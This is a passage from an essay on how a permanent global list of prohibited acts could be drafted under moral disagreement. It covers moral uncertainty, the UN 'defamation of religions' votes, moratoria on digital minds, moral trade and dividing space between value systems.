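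The method's answer also depends on whether decisions are taken separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism, which treats the donation as much more important, and commonsense morality, which treats the killing as much more important. Under the method, she should flip a coin for each decision if she takes them separately, but refuse to kill and fund the work on extinction if she takes them together. Someone judging a whole prohibition list could likewise ban what one theory condemns most strongly and permit what another values most. Judging each ban separately would rule out that trade.

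In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) reports that by 2024 they considered it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior, and defends a version modeled on a market. Each moral theory has a representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that theory and trades only if it gains from the trade. Someone torn between a theory that favors creating more people and one that opposes it would waste her money by splitting it equally between a fertility program and a contraception program. The representatives would instead agree to buy malaria nets, which both theories rate above doing nothing.

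A global ban can't be divided among representatives, so for choices like this Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket. In the digital minds example, the draw would be worth −80 to the "catastrophe" representative and +8 to the other. Banning only mistreatment is worth −20 and +9 respectively, so both would agree to it before the draw. If no compromise is available, one variant of their method picks the option most likely to win the lottery, which is permission.

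### Is moral uncertainty relevant at all?

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman thinks hedging against moral uncertainty is a mistake. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), she imagines Bob, who has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter. After listening to speeches claiming that it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive, he gives the claim 10% credence. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, hedging would require him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach his daughter anyway, and that she could rightly resent him if he refused.

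Harman's main objection to the theory that people ought to act on their moral credences is that it would excuse terrible acts done out of sincere conviction. If the theory were true, someone completely certain of a false moral view would be doing what she ought to do when she followed it, and would be blameless. Harman holds that sincere conviction does not excuse such acts, though she admits that this premise is controversial. She thinks what people should do depends on what morality really requires and on their beliefs about the *nonmoral* facts. On this account, a slaveholder with 10% credence in abolitionism should stop beating the people he has enslaved because beating them is wrong, whatever his credence.

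Harman accepts caution about facts. In another of her cases, a police officer at a shooting range thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets, so she shouldn't shoot. Harman's objection therefore leaves much of the case for protecting digital minds intact, since the uncertainty there is largely about a factual question, whether a computer can suffer. Her objection weakens the case for hedging against enhancement more, because whether designing a child's genes makes her less than an equal is mostly a moral question, and on Harman's account a low credence in the wrong moral answer gives nobody a reason to act.

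Her distinction is hard to apply when people can't tell which kind of doubt they have, as with Sophie and the chickens. It is also of little use to the drafters of a list, who would all say they were doing what morality really requires. A defender of hedging could answer that Bob's mistake was to give the speeches a 10% credence. Barrett and Schmidt allow for this answer. On one version of their argument only rational credences count, and they suggest that a high credence in a deeply racist view would not be rational. But then somebody has to decide which moral views deserve 10% and which deserve almost nothing, and people who disagree about the bans will probably disagree about that too.

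## Whose catastrophes would count, and how long would the list become?

Drafters could use the simpler rule of listing any ban that a major tradition thinks prevents a catastrophe. They would not have to decide, for example, whether the Vatican's fears about enhancement deserve a credence of 10% or 2%. But they would still have to decide which traditions are major, and then accept every catastrophe those traditions named.

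### What makes a tradition major?

The most obvious test is the number of adherents. Christianity and Islam each have about two billion, and Hinduism has over a billion. A threshold of 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, would exclude Judaism, which has roughly 15 million adherents, and the Quakers, who have fewer than half a million. Yet Quakers were among the first Christians to organize against slavery, and in 1776 their Philadelphia meeting forbade its members to own slaves.

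A tradition's size also depends on how it is defined. Christianity as a whole is easily large enough to count, but the Catholic Church condemns abortion and some Protestant churches accept it, so there is no single Christian view to put on the list. If believers could copy themselves as digital minds, a small sect could quickly become a major tradition.

Counting only traditions above a certain age would filter out fads, but it would also decide much of the dispute over enhancement in advance. A 500-year minimum, for example, would include the Vatican and exclude the transhumanists. Age is also a poor guide to wisdom about digital minds, because no tradition has considered them for long.

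Many political philosophers would ask whether a view is reasonable, meaning roughly that its adherents will cooperate on fair terms and accept that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing. Shadd (2016), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, argues that far more people pass this test than its supporters expect. His example is a follower of the nineteenth-century anarchist Mikhail Bakunin who values freedom, equality and a wide variety of communities, and therefore rejects any centralized state, even one that only keeps the peace. Such a person could say that the global enforcer is itself the catastrophe to prevent. The drafters could define "reasonable" to require accepting an enforcer, but Shadd points out that this kind of move begs the question.

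Finally, the drafters could count a fear if experts gave it a credence of at least, say, 5%. This would work fairly well for factual questions, such as whether settlers could steer an asteroid toward the Earth. It is much less clear who counts as an expert on whether designing a child's genes usurps the role of God. A panel of theologians and a panel of secular philosophers would probably give very different numbers, so the result would depend largely on who chose the panel.

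### Would the traditions agree on who belongs?

The drafters might ask the admitted traditions to approve the admission test. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, shows why this is difficult. He considers a principle that nobody may use a doctrine to justify political power unless every member of some group can accept that doctrine. Suppose the group is all redheads. Many redheads would think it absurd to give redheads a veto, so the principle would fail its own test. The principle can pass only if the group is what Estlund calls "insular", meaning that each member recognizes the veto of all the other members and of nobody else.

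Lister doubts that real moral views fit this pattern. To adapt his argument, suppose seven traditions are ordered from most permissive to most restrictive, and adherents of each recognize only traditions within two places of their own. If the drafters admit numbers 3, 4 and 5, all three accept one another, but number 3 would also admit 1 and 2, and number 5 would also admit 6 and 7. If the drafters admit all seven, number 1 rejects 4 through 7. No group, whatever its size, has members who all accept exactly the traditions in it. For that to happen, traditions at one edge of the group would have to accept those at the other edge while rejecting close neighbors outside the group.

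People might instead judge other traditions by their honesty or willingness to listen, which may have little to do with how strict those traditions are. But Lister suspects that people who barely meet such a standard would set it differently from people who meet it easily.

Estlund answers by making acceptance of the correct standard one of the qualifications, so everyone admitted agrees on the standard by definition. Lister objects that this exempts the standard from the test everything else has to pass. A sect could do the same. Estlund's own example is the Branch Davidians, an American religious group whose members might recognize one another's veto and nobody else's. The drafters would therefore have to defend their test as correct, including to the people it shut out, just as they would have to defend the default of permission. They could not claim that the traditions had agreed on it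 among themselves.

A list of uncontested bans has the same difficulty, since somebody must decide which traditions have a say. But admitting another tradition can only shorten that list, whereas it can only lengthen a list of every tradition's catastrophes. Permissive people would therefore want to admit many traditions to the first process and few to the second, and restrictive people would want the reverse.

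### Who speaks for digital minds and people not yet born?

The beings with the most at stake might not exist yet, and so belong to no tradition. A trustee could speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. A trustee who could add permanent bans to a global list would be far more powerful.

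It would also be unclear what the trustee should ask for. Any honest trustee for digital minds would oppose torturing them. But a trustee who shared Metzinger's fears would want a ban on creating them, while one who expected their lives to be wonderful would want to stop anyone from preventing it. The minds themselves could never settle this disagreement, because none of them would exist if the ban succeeded. Each side would probably nominate a trustee who already agreed with it.

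It would be better in principle to wait until digital minds exist and ask them, but their answers could be unreliable, because a company that can design a mind to consent to its own misery, as Bostrom and Shulman feared, can also design one to say it is well.

### How long would the list get?

Under this rule, as under a default that forbids disputed acts, every tradition adds its bans to everyone else's. Suppose ten traditions each name three catastrophes, with no overlap. The list then has 30 bans, and each tradition's adherents have to live under 27 they did not ask for.

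Many of these bans would have nothing to do with advanced technology. Catholics who equate abortion with murder would want it banned, and people who think animals matter morally might want to ban eating meat. Someone who believes that leaving the faith leads to eternal punishment may consider apostasy worse than murder, and believers in many places have thought that blasphemy could bring divine punishment on a whole community. A list that included all four bans would prohibit ordinary behavior, including eating meat, which most people do, and much of what people say in everyday conversation.

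Some countries already have the death penalty for apostasy or blasphemy. *UNHRC Urged to End Apostasy and Blasphemy Executions* (2026) reports that the Jubilee Campaign, a human rights group, counts 11 of them. But in October, Humanists International (2026) welcomed new guidance that calls on states to repeal their blasphemy laws.

The catastrophe rule therefore favors the people who fear the most catastrophes, just as unanimity favors those who want the fewest bans. Its mistakes may also be harder to escape. If the list wrongly omits a ban on apostasy, a strict community can still expel apostates, but if the list wrongly includes one, nobody anywhere is allowed to change religion. Someone who believes apostasy would lead to catastrophe can reply that the victims of that catastrophe would have no escape either.

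### The campaign against "defamation of religions"

The nearest real case is a United Nations dispute that *Defamation of Religion* (Blitt, 2011) traces to 1999. Pakistan, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed a resolution on hatred and intolerance toward Islam. Germany objected that other religions suffered too. The two sides compromised on a text called "Defamation of religions", and the European Union added that it attached no legal meaning to the word "defamation". By 2011, UN bodies had passed nearly twenty resolutions on the subject and commissioned nearly thirty reports without ever defining the term.

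From 2005, the UN General Assembly voted every year on defamation of religions. *Combating defamation of religions* (2005) passed by almost two to one. The most votes in favor came in 2006, after European newspapers had printed cartoons that many Muslims found offensive, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 46 Third Committee Texts on Human Rights Issues* reports. Support was still strong for the Assembly's 2007 resolution, but it fell sharply in 2008, according to the United Nations, and was weakest for the 2010 resolution.

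| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favor, ignoring abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 101 | 53 | 20 | 66% |
| 2006 | 111 | 54 | 18 | 67% |
| 2007 | 108 | 51 | 25 | 68% |
| 2008 | 86 | 53 | 42 | 62% |
| 2009 | 80 | 61 | 42 | 57% |
| 2010 | 79 | 67 | 40 | 54% |

Under a rule requiring two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, the ban would have passed in 2006 and 2007 and failed in all the other years. If the world had drawn up a permanent list in 2007, the ban might still be on it. But the resolutions were not binding, so governments risked little by voting for them, and some would surely have been more careful about a permanent ban. Under the catastrophe rule, none of these votes would have mattered. Islam passes any test of size or age, so its representatives could have put the ban on the list in 1999 by saying that the ban prevented a catastrophe.

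ISHR, a group that monitors UN human rights debates, describes the growing opposition in *Support for ‘defamation of religion’ continues to decline*. Mexico, Chile, Panama and Uruguay voted against the resolution in the Assembly for the first time in 2009, and Argentina moved from abstaining to opposing it in 2010. Opponents argued that human rights law protects people, not religions, and ISHR feared that the wording would lend support to blasphemy laws. The smaller Human Rights Council passed *Combating defamation of religions* (2010) by only 20 votes to 17.

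In March 2011 the sponsors accepted a different text, the UN Human Rights Council's *Combating intolerance, negative stereotyping and stigmatization* (2011), usually known as Resolution 16/18, which the Council adopted without a vote. It concerns hatred of people because of their religion and does not mention defamation. The only speech it asks governments to criminalize is incitement to imminent violence, and it otherwise recommends education, dialogue and open debate. Falling support probably helped change the sponsors' minds. In The National's *Islamic group drops demand that UN support religious defamation*, an analyst at the campaign group Human Rights First also pointed to the assassinations that year of two Pakistani officials who had criticized their country's blasphemy laws.

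So governments reached agreement once they dropped the contested ban, but they interpreted the resolution differently. According to Blitt, the United States presented it as the end of a false conflict between religious feeling and free speech, while the Islamic organization called it an alternative approach and went on supporting a defamation ban in its own resolutions. The dispute returned in 2023, after people burned copies of the Quran in Sweden. The Council voted 28 to 12, with 7 abstentions, for a Pakistani resolution that treated desecrating holy books as religious hatred, according to Humanists International's *UN passes contested resolution condemning “desecration of sacred books and religious symbols”* (2023). Diplomats can accept a text that each side interprets in its own way, but a global enforcer would have to choose one interpretation and impose it.

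### Bans that conflict

Followers of two religions may each consider the other's central teaching blasphemous. If the list banned both teachings, enforcing it would require silencing both groups, although each wanted to silence only the other.

The conflict over digital minds is worse. One tradition may consider it a catastrophe to create them, and another may consider it a catastrophe to prevent their creation. Suppose the list bans both creating digital minds and stopping others from creating them. People could obey both bans by choosing not to create any. But as soon as someone tried, the enforcer would have to break the second ban to enforce the first. Exempting the enforcer from the ban on interference would make that ban nearly worthless, because only the enforcer could stop the creation of digital minds everywhere.

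The drafters could weigh one catastrophe against the other, but they would need a common scale or a substitute such as variance normalization, which the simple rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Or they could drop both bans, but digital minds would then be permitted by default again, which favors the side that wants them.

If conflicting bans cancel out, the catastrophe rule starts to resemble a unanimity rule. Transhumanists could keep a ban on enhancement off the list by declaring that the ban itself would be a catastrophe, which many of them sincerely believe. The rule would then add only bans that one tradition considers vital and the others merely dislike. A ban on torturing digital minds might qualify, if its opponents thought searching computers was a nuisance rather than a disaster. That would be a fairly sensible result, provided everyone described their fears honestly.

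### The reward for exaggerating

Suppose there are ten groups, and members of each regard one practice as a catastrophe and mildly dislike four others, with no overlap between groups. A ban on a mildly disliked practice is worth 5 points to the group that wants it and takes 2 points from each of the other nine. If everyone is honest, the list has ten bans, one for each catastrophe.

If one group also calls its four mild dislikes catastrophes, it gains 20 points and each of the others loses 8. A group gains by exaggerating whatever the other groups do, so they all have a reason to do it. If they all do, the list grows to 50 bans, and each group gains 20 points from its own extra bans but loses 72 from everyone else's.

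The sponsors of the defamation resolutions had a similar incentive. Human rights law already prohibited incitement to religious hatred, so they had a better chance of getting a ban if insults to religion counted as incitement. In 2010 they replaced "defamation" with "vilification" in most of the text and, as ISHR noted, linked it to incitement in several places. Blitt describes a parallel effort in a UN committee on racism, where the Islamic organization sought criminal penalties for publishing offensive language about things believers hold sacred. He considers the strategy cynical, which may be too harsh, since even UN experts who rejected the idea of defaming a religion agreed that intolerance of Muslims was growing. But sincere people also learn to describe their objections in terms that will succeed.

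Limiting the number of objections per group would help keep the list short. If each of the ten groups could name only one catastrophe, each would name the practice it feared most, and the list would go back to ten bans. However, a group that feared two catastrophes would have to tolerate one of them, and a group that feared none could use its objection on something trivial. Groups would also have reason to split into denominations to get more objections, or to word a single ban so broadly that it covered everything they disliked. For example, a group could have used its one objection to ban "defamation of religions", a term that nobody defined in over a decade.

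Budgets can also cause groups to leave out a ban they all want. Suppose two groups each value a shared ban at 100 points, and each also wants a separate ban worth 60. If both name the shared ban, each gets 100. If one group expects the other to name it, that group can name its own separate ban and get 160. But if both try this, nobody names the shared ban, and each group gets only 60. The groups could avoid this by coordinating, if they trusted each other enough.

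### Narrower rules

The drafters could instead restrict which acts a tradition may propose to ban. They might consider only irreversible acts, only acts with victims, or only acts whose effects spread beyond the community that allows them.

| Act | Impossible to undo? | Victims everyone recognizes? | Effects on other communities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an engineered pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
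| Creating digital minds | Yes, except by deleting them | Disputed | Possibly, through competition |
| Heritable enhancement | Partly | Disputed | Gradual |
| Settling other galaxies | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Abortion | Yes | Disputed | Few |
| Eating meat | Yes, for the animal | Disputed | Some, through climate and disease |
| Apostasy | No, unless it leads to damnation | No | Few |
| Blasphemy | Mostly no | Disputed | Yes, online |

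Requiring irreversible harm excludes less than it seems to, because every killing is irreversible, including the killing of a chicken, and a believer can say that nothing is more irreversible than damnation. Requiring a victim would not settle most of these disputes, because they are about who counts as one. The drafters would exclude nearly every contested ban if they required victims whom everyone recognizes, and very few if they accepted any victim whom some tradition recognizes.

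The test of whether a community can keep the effects to itself shortens the list the most. It removes apostasy and abortion, and probably meat if governments handle the pollution separately. Adding the irreversibility test leaves the pandemic, which is on the list anyway, and the settlement of other galaxies. It might also leave digital minds that could copy themselves across borders or outcompete everyone else. People who object to these can't protect themselves by living apart, so they have an unusually strong claim to a say, whatever their tradition. This version also rewards exaggeration less, because outsiders can check whether an act has effects across borders more easily than how deeply someone objects to it.

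A test that counts only harm to other communities would not cover cruelty that stayed within one. A country could torture a billion digital minds in a sealed data center without affecting its neighbors. In 1840, the same test would have covered the Atlantic slave trade, which crossed borders, but not slavery on a plantation in Virginia.

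## What lies between a permanent ban and free permission?

The drafters could ban an act for a limited time, tax it, confine it to certain regions, let its opponents pay others to give it up, or bind only the communities that agree. Each option gives both sides part of what they want.

| Arrangement | What the permissive side gets | What the restrictive side gets | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
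| Moratorium | The act later, if conditions are met | A ban on everyone for now | It never ends, or ends too soon |
| Tax or license | The act, at a price | Less of the act | Companies hide what they are doing |
| Division of space | The act in some regions | Regions without it | Some people object to the act everywhere |
| Moral trade | Something in return for restraint | Less of the act | Threats, and people who refuse to deal |
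| Supermajority vote | Protection from narrow majorities | Bans with wide support | Whatever comes first is hard to change |
| Opt-in ban | Freedom to stay out | An enforceable ban at home | Outsiders carry on |

### Bans with an exit

Metzinger's moratorium on artificial consciousness would run until 2050 unless new evidence changed the date. The philosopher Bradford Saad, a coauthor of the survey in which specialists mildly favored a moratorium, would instead end one when certain conditions are met. In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, Saad argues that the reasons for preventing digital minds may be temporary. People who created digital minds now would probably mistreat them, out of indifference or ignorance. But people may come to care about digital minds and learn what is good for them, and a ban would then lose most of its justification. Someone who thinks it wrong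 to create any new being would still want a permanent ban, but Saad suggests that even this person might accept a temporary one, because the alternative is no rule at all.

Saad sorts the possible exit conditions into four classes and leaves open which of them to adopt. Each has an obvious weakness.

| Class | The ban could end when | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | The risk of mass digital suffering is low enough | The two sides disagree about how low is enough |
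| Technological | People can reliably monitor how a digital mind is faring | The monitor relies on a false theory of consciousness |
| Epistemic | Experts broadly agree on which systems are digital minds and what is good for them | Each side wants to choose the experts |
| Societal | Institutions exist to protect digital minds, or voters support another policy | Voters mainly want cheap labor |

The conditions also have to be concrete enough to check. Saad thinks they should be stricter if ending the ban would be hard to reverse. A reversal could stop the creation of new digital minds but protect existing ones, which avoids the problem of deleting them. Saad also wants a way to adjust the conditions as evidence comes in. That is sensible, but it would let either side try to change the conditions in its own favor.

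An exit condition works only if it matches the objection behind the ban. The wording of the whaling moratorium implied that better science might allow catch limits above zero, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. But better science could not satisfy the members who objected to killing whales at all. The commission later had a procedure for calculating safe catches, but members also had to agree on how to supervise the whalers. They gave up in 2006 after 12 years of talks, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), which campaigns against whaling. By January 2026, the moratorium had lasted 40 years (Mongabay, 2026).

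Heritable enhancement could raise the same problem. If a religious group's real objection is that parents are taking the place of God, proof that gene editing is medically safe would not change its mind. Transhumanists would then be unwise to accept a moratorium meant to end once safety is proven, if the group could block it from ending.

### What waiting is worth

The earlier example about the mass creation of digital minds can show when a moratorium is worth its cost. With 20% credence in "catastrophe" (−100), 70% in "mildly good" (+10) and 10% in "enormously good" (+200), permission scored +7 and a permanent ban 0. Suppose a moratorium would cost 5% of the good but reveal which view is right. People would then go ahead only if the act was good, so waiting is worth

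0.95 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 200) = 25.65

This is far better than 7, because waiting avoids an expected loss of 20 and gives up only 1.35 of expected good.

The moratorium might become permanent, like the one on whaling, and then it would be worth 0. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting still beats permission as long as 25.65 × (1 − *q*) is more than 7, which requires *q* to be below about 73%. So even someone who thinks the moratorium is more likely than not to last forever could have reason to support it.

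The benefit of waiting depends on learning something. If people wait, learn nothing and then go ahead anyway, the result is 25.65 − 20 = 5.65, which is worse than going ahead at once. But the answer need not be certain. The table includes a moratorium whose final verdict has an 80% chance of being right, whichever view is true.

| Policy | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|
| Ban forever | 0 |
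| Permit now | +7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then permit | +5.7 |
| Wait for a verdict that is right 80% of the time | +16.5 |
| Wait and learn which view is right | +25.7 |

A verdict would have to be right only about 59% of the time for waiting to match permission now.

People who would otherwise choose a permanent ban have the opposite worry, that the moratorium will end too soon. In the original example, with 20% credence in catastrophe and 80% in "mildly good", the ban was worth 0 and permission −12. A moratorium that settled which was true would be worth 7.6, but one that lapsed without an answer, with the act then going ahead, would be worth −12.4. The moratorium is therefore better than the ban unless the chance of such a lapse is above 38%.

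It is unclear how much people would learn during a pause. *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience* argues for one but concedes that we may never know more than we do now about what created minds experience. Moral questions may be even harder. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that people will come to agree on ethics even with superintelligent advisers. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and the two think more of it could move people's views apart, just as two walkers who start at the same spot are still close together after ten meters but may be far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect many people to want advice only on how to pursue the values they already have.

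If they are right, each side could come out of a moratorium more confident in its own view, and the calculation would no longer describe what happens. A moratorium is therefore better suited to a dispute about whether computers can suffer than to one about whether designing children is wrong. The loss from waiting also varies, and is probably much smaller for expansion than for medical enhancement.

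### Putting a time limit on the whole arrangement

The list itself could be temporary. Forethought wants to renegotiate the first world arrangement because it expects people to design a better one once they have thought longer and have advanced AI to help them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty under which the parties would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

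The model is Intelsat, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The interim agreements gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and in return it promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%, so the strongest member gave up its majority roughly as promised. But Intelsat was a telephone and television network, and a government that controlled a global enforcer would have far more to lose by giving up control.

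The United Nations is a less encouraging precedent. Its founders expected a conference to review the UN Charter by 1955, but it has still not taken place, according to the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*. Calling one that year would have been fairly easy. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* says it needed only a simple majority of the General Assembly and the votes of any seven Security Council members. The department expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but many other governments had reservations about the timing. The Assembly decided to hold the conference at "an appropriate time" but never set a date. *Reviving Article 109*, by the world federation campaign group WFM-IGP, adds that all five permanent members of the council would have had to ratify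 any changes the conference recommended.

A temporary list would need a rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the old list simply continues, anyone who prefers it can stall the talks. If the whole list lapses, the world also loses its bans on conquest and engineered pandemics. The drafters could instead keep the uncontested bans and let only the contested ones expire.

A time limit on the list also doesn't prevent irreversible acts. If the interim list permits expansion, settlers may be impossible to recall by the time the permanent talks begin. The restrictive side would therefore want a moratorium on such acts for the same period, and the permissive side could accept one more easily if it was sure to end in five years.

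### Taxes, licenses and liability

In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad argues that prevention comes in degrees, just as a vaccine can do a great deal of good without wiping out a disease. Many people instead assume that preventing digital minds would take a universal ban, and dismiss the idea because such a ban seems out of reach.

Saad's alternatives depend on markers, features that make it more likely that an AI system matters morally. Candidates include a body, the ability to go on learning after training and certain kinds of feedback within the system. Governments could use them in several ways:

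- **Taxes and subsidies.** Developers would pay more for systems with more markers, perhaps in proportion to how widely they used them. Governments could also subsidize competitive systems that lack the markers.
- **Liability and insurance.** Developers would pay penalties for mistreating digital minds. The penalty would depend on how likely it was that the system mattered morally and on how bad the treatment was. Developers might also have to buy insurance, which would cost more for riskier systems.
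- **Tests and licenses.** A system with few markers could go on sale at once. One above a certain threshold would need more tests, and one above a higher threshold would need a license. To get it, the developer might have to interview the system about its welfare and promise to preserve it rather than delete it.

These measures work best when companies lose little money by avoiding markers. Saad compares this to choosing between two cements for a skyscraper. One sets faster, but the building won't be finished any sooner if the builders are waiting for contractors and inspectors. Similarly, an AI with a separate memory might be as useful to a company as one that keeps learning. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million from a system with markers and $45 million from one without. A tax of more than $5 million on the first system would make it switch. If the system without markers would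 earn only $10 million, the tax would have to exceed $40 million.

Under a tax or strict licensing, the permissive side can still create digital minds when the benefits are large enough. The restrictive side gets fewer digital minds, but how much it values that depends on why it objects to them. People who mainly fear mistreatment might find strict licensing nearly as good as a ban, while people who think creating digital minds is an atrocity would see a tax as letting others pay to commit one.

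*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a similar arrangement for a company that trains robots with a very effective but painful algorithm. After a long political fight, lawmakers let the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need, much as scientists sometimes must before experimenting on animals.

The main danger is that companies could cheat by exploiting loopholes in the definition of a marker or making the markers harder to detect. People would then mistreat digital minds without recognizing them. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* adds that strict local rules may only drive developers to other countries. A global authority could prevent this by taxing and licensing developers everywhere, but it would then be an ordinary regulator. A narrow enforcer could ban unlicensed digital minds and leave licensing to national governments,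 but then the most lenient government would set the standard unless the list specified a minimum.

### Dividing space

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a future that seems good by common-sense standards, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the greatest possible sum of well-being. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill say each group would then get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. The majority would have more room than it could ever want, and the utilitarians would give up very little. By Tomasik's figures, the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars and the Virgo Supercluster about 200 trillion, so the utilitarians would give up at most 0.2% of the supercluster's stars. With Bostrom's lower estimate for the supercluster, that share would be 1 to 4%.

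Dividing space would also suit restrictive communities that only want to live by their own rules, but not people who object to an act wherever it happens. Suppose a group thinks creating any digital mind is a grave wrong, and utilitarians plan to create equal numbers of them in each of a thousand galaxies. Giving the group one galaxy would prevent a thousandth of the wrong. To prevent half, the group would need 500 galaxies, most of which it would want only to keep digital minds out. The utilitarians would then have to give up half of what they wanted.

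Sometimes two groups can share the same resources by creating something both of them value. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Similarly, people who want a vast number of digital minds and people who fear digital suffering could agree to create only minds that cannot suffer badly, if anyone learns how to make them. This would address Metzinger's main worry, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to artificial minds as such. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that similar values can be harder to combine than very different ones. For example, two people who want to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

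Any deal about distant galaxies would be hard to police. Tomasik calculates that if representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster met at its center, messages from the farthest galaxies would take 55 million years to reach them, and their decisions would take another 55 million to get back. Inspectors could travel with the settlers, but the settlers could destroy them. Tomasik therefore thinks the best time to divide space is before the first ships leave. Either each group would get its own region, or every ship would carry the same agreed mixture of values. The deal would still have to last billions of years among minds that keep learning and changing.

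### Paying people to hold back

A restrictive group could also offer something in exchange for restraint. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals, and Paul, who thinks animals don't matter morally but cares a great deal about global poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. An exchange like this between parties with different values is a moral trade.

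Even direct opponents can do this. In another of Ord's examples, one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and a colleague plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it. They realize the donations would largely cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

Tomasik applies the idea to a struggle for control of the future. Ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and their opponents want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. The ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species. As a compromise, their opponents could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that both sides would value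 this compromise at about 60.

Permission by default would change that bargain. Suppose the two sides are instead fighting over digital minds, with the same numbers. Before anyone writes a list, each side prefers a compromise worth 60 to a fight worth 50. Once an enforcer prevents the fight and permits the act, the permissive side already has 100 and would lose 40 by compromising. To get a compromise, the restrictive side would have to offer it something else worth at least 40.

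| | Permissive side | Restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Fight, before there is a list | 50 | 50 |
| Compromise | 60 | 60 |
| No deal, under a default of permission | 100 | 0 |

A deal is still possible, because the restrictive side gains 60 from the compromise and might be able to give up something it values at less than that. In Ord's account, too, a trade has to leave both parties better off than they would be without one. The default therefore determines which side has to make a concession. If disputed acts were forbidden by default, the permissive side would have to offer something in exchange for permission.

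Some people will not trade on any terms. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept a concession on another sacred value. A religious group that refused money to tolerate enhancement might agree to tolerate it in exchange for a ban on digital minds. Others may prefer to gamble. Someone who thinks a mind twice as large is four times as valuable would consider half of the universe worth only a quarter of the whole, so they would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything than a guaranteed half.

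Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that even willing parties need. In his example, Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, and also that he would not have stopped without the deal. A global enforcer could help with the first kind by checking whether a country had kept its promise not to create digital minds, if the list made breaking such promises an offense. But it could not easily tell whether the country had ever intended to create any. Ord also points out that a trade can make things worse in the view of people who had no part in it. For example, two governments might settle a dispute over digital minds in a way that satisfies them both but leaves the minds worse off.

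### Threats

People can also get concessions by threatening to do something terrible. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether he gives in or refuses, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed.

Digital minds could make such threats much worse, because someone with enough computers could threaten to create a billion suffering minds. If the list left out a ban on torturing them, the enforcer would have no reason to interfere. People with restrictive values would be the natural targets, since the threat only works on someone who cares about the suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out threats could wipe out most of the value of the future even if it used only a small share of resources.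 A ban on torturing digital minds would remove the most obvious threat and make honest trade safer, which gives some people who care little about digital minds a reason to support it.

Threats that look like ordinary plans are harder to deal with. Ord mentions that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A company could likewise build a data center for digital minds because it expects a religious group to buy it out. Neyman's ban on extortion would require the enforcer to judge whether the company really wanted the data center. Ord thinks people would stop offering such deals if they believed the offers were making things worse. That would limit the damage, but it would also end the honest trades in that area.

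### Bans that nobody can buy out

A permanent ban can also prevent trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban something it doesn't especially value but that a minority values very highly. Suppose a ban on enhancement is worth 10 to the majority, while the minority loses 100. If the minority could buy an exemption for 50, both sides would gain. If the list is permanent and the enforcer can't grant exemptions, the minority loses 100 so that the majority can gain 10. Permission leaves more room for bargaining, because opponents can still pay people to hold back, at least until somebody does something irreversible.

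The list could therefore let a ban's supporters waive it. In 2012, American researchers proposed a similar system for whaling, with quotas that whalers could use or sell to conservation groups, who would leave them unused. The whaling commission did not adopt it. The list would also need a rule for who can grant a waiver. If every supporter of the ban had to agree, a single one could hold out for an enormous payment. If a vote was enough, some supporters would see others take money to allow what they considered an atrocity. And if the ban protects digital minds, neither side has an obvious right to sell that protection.

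### Supermajorities and renewal votes

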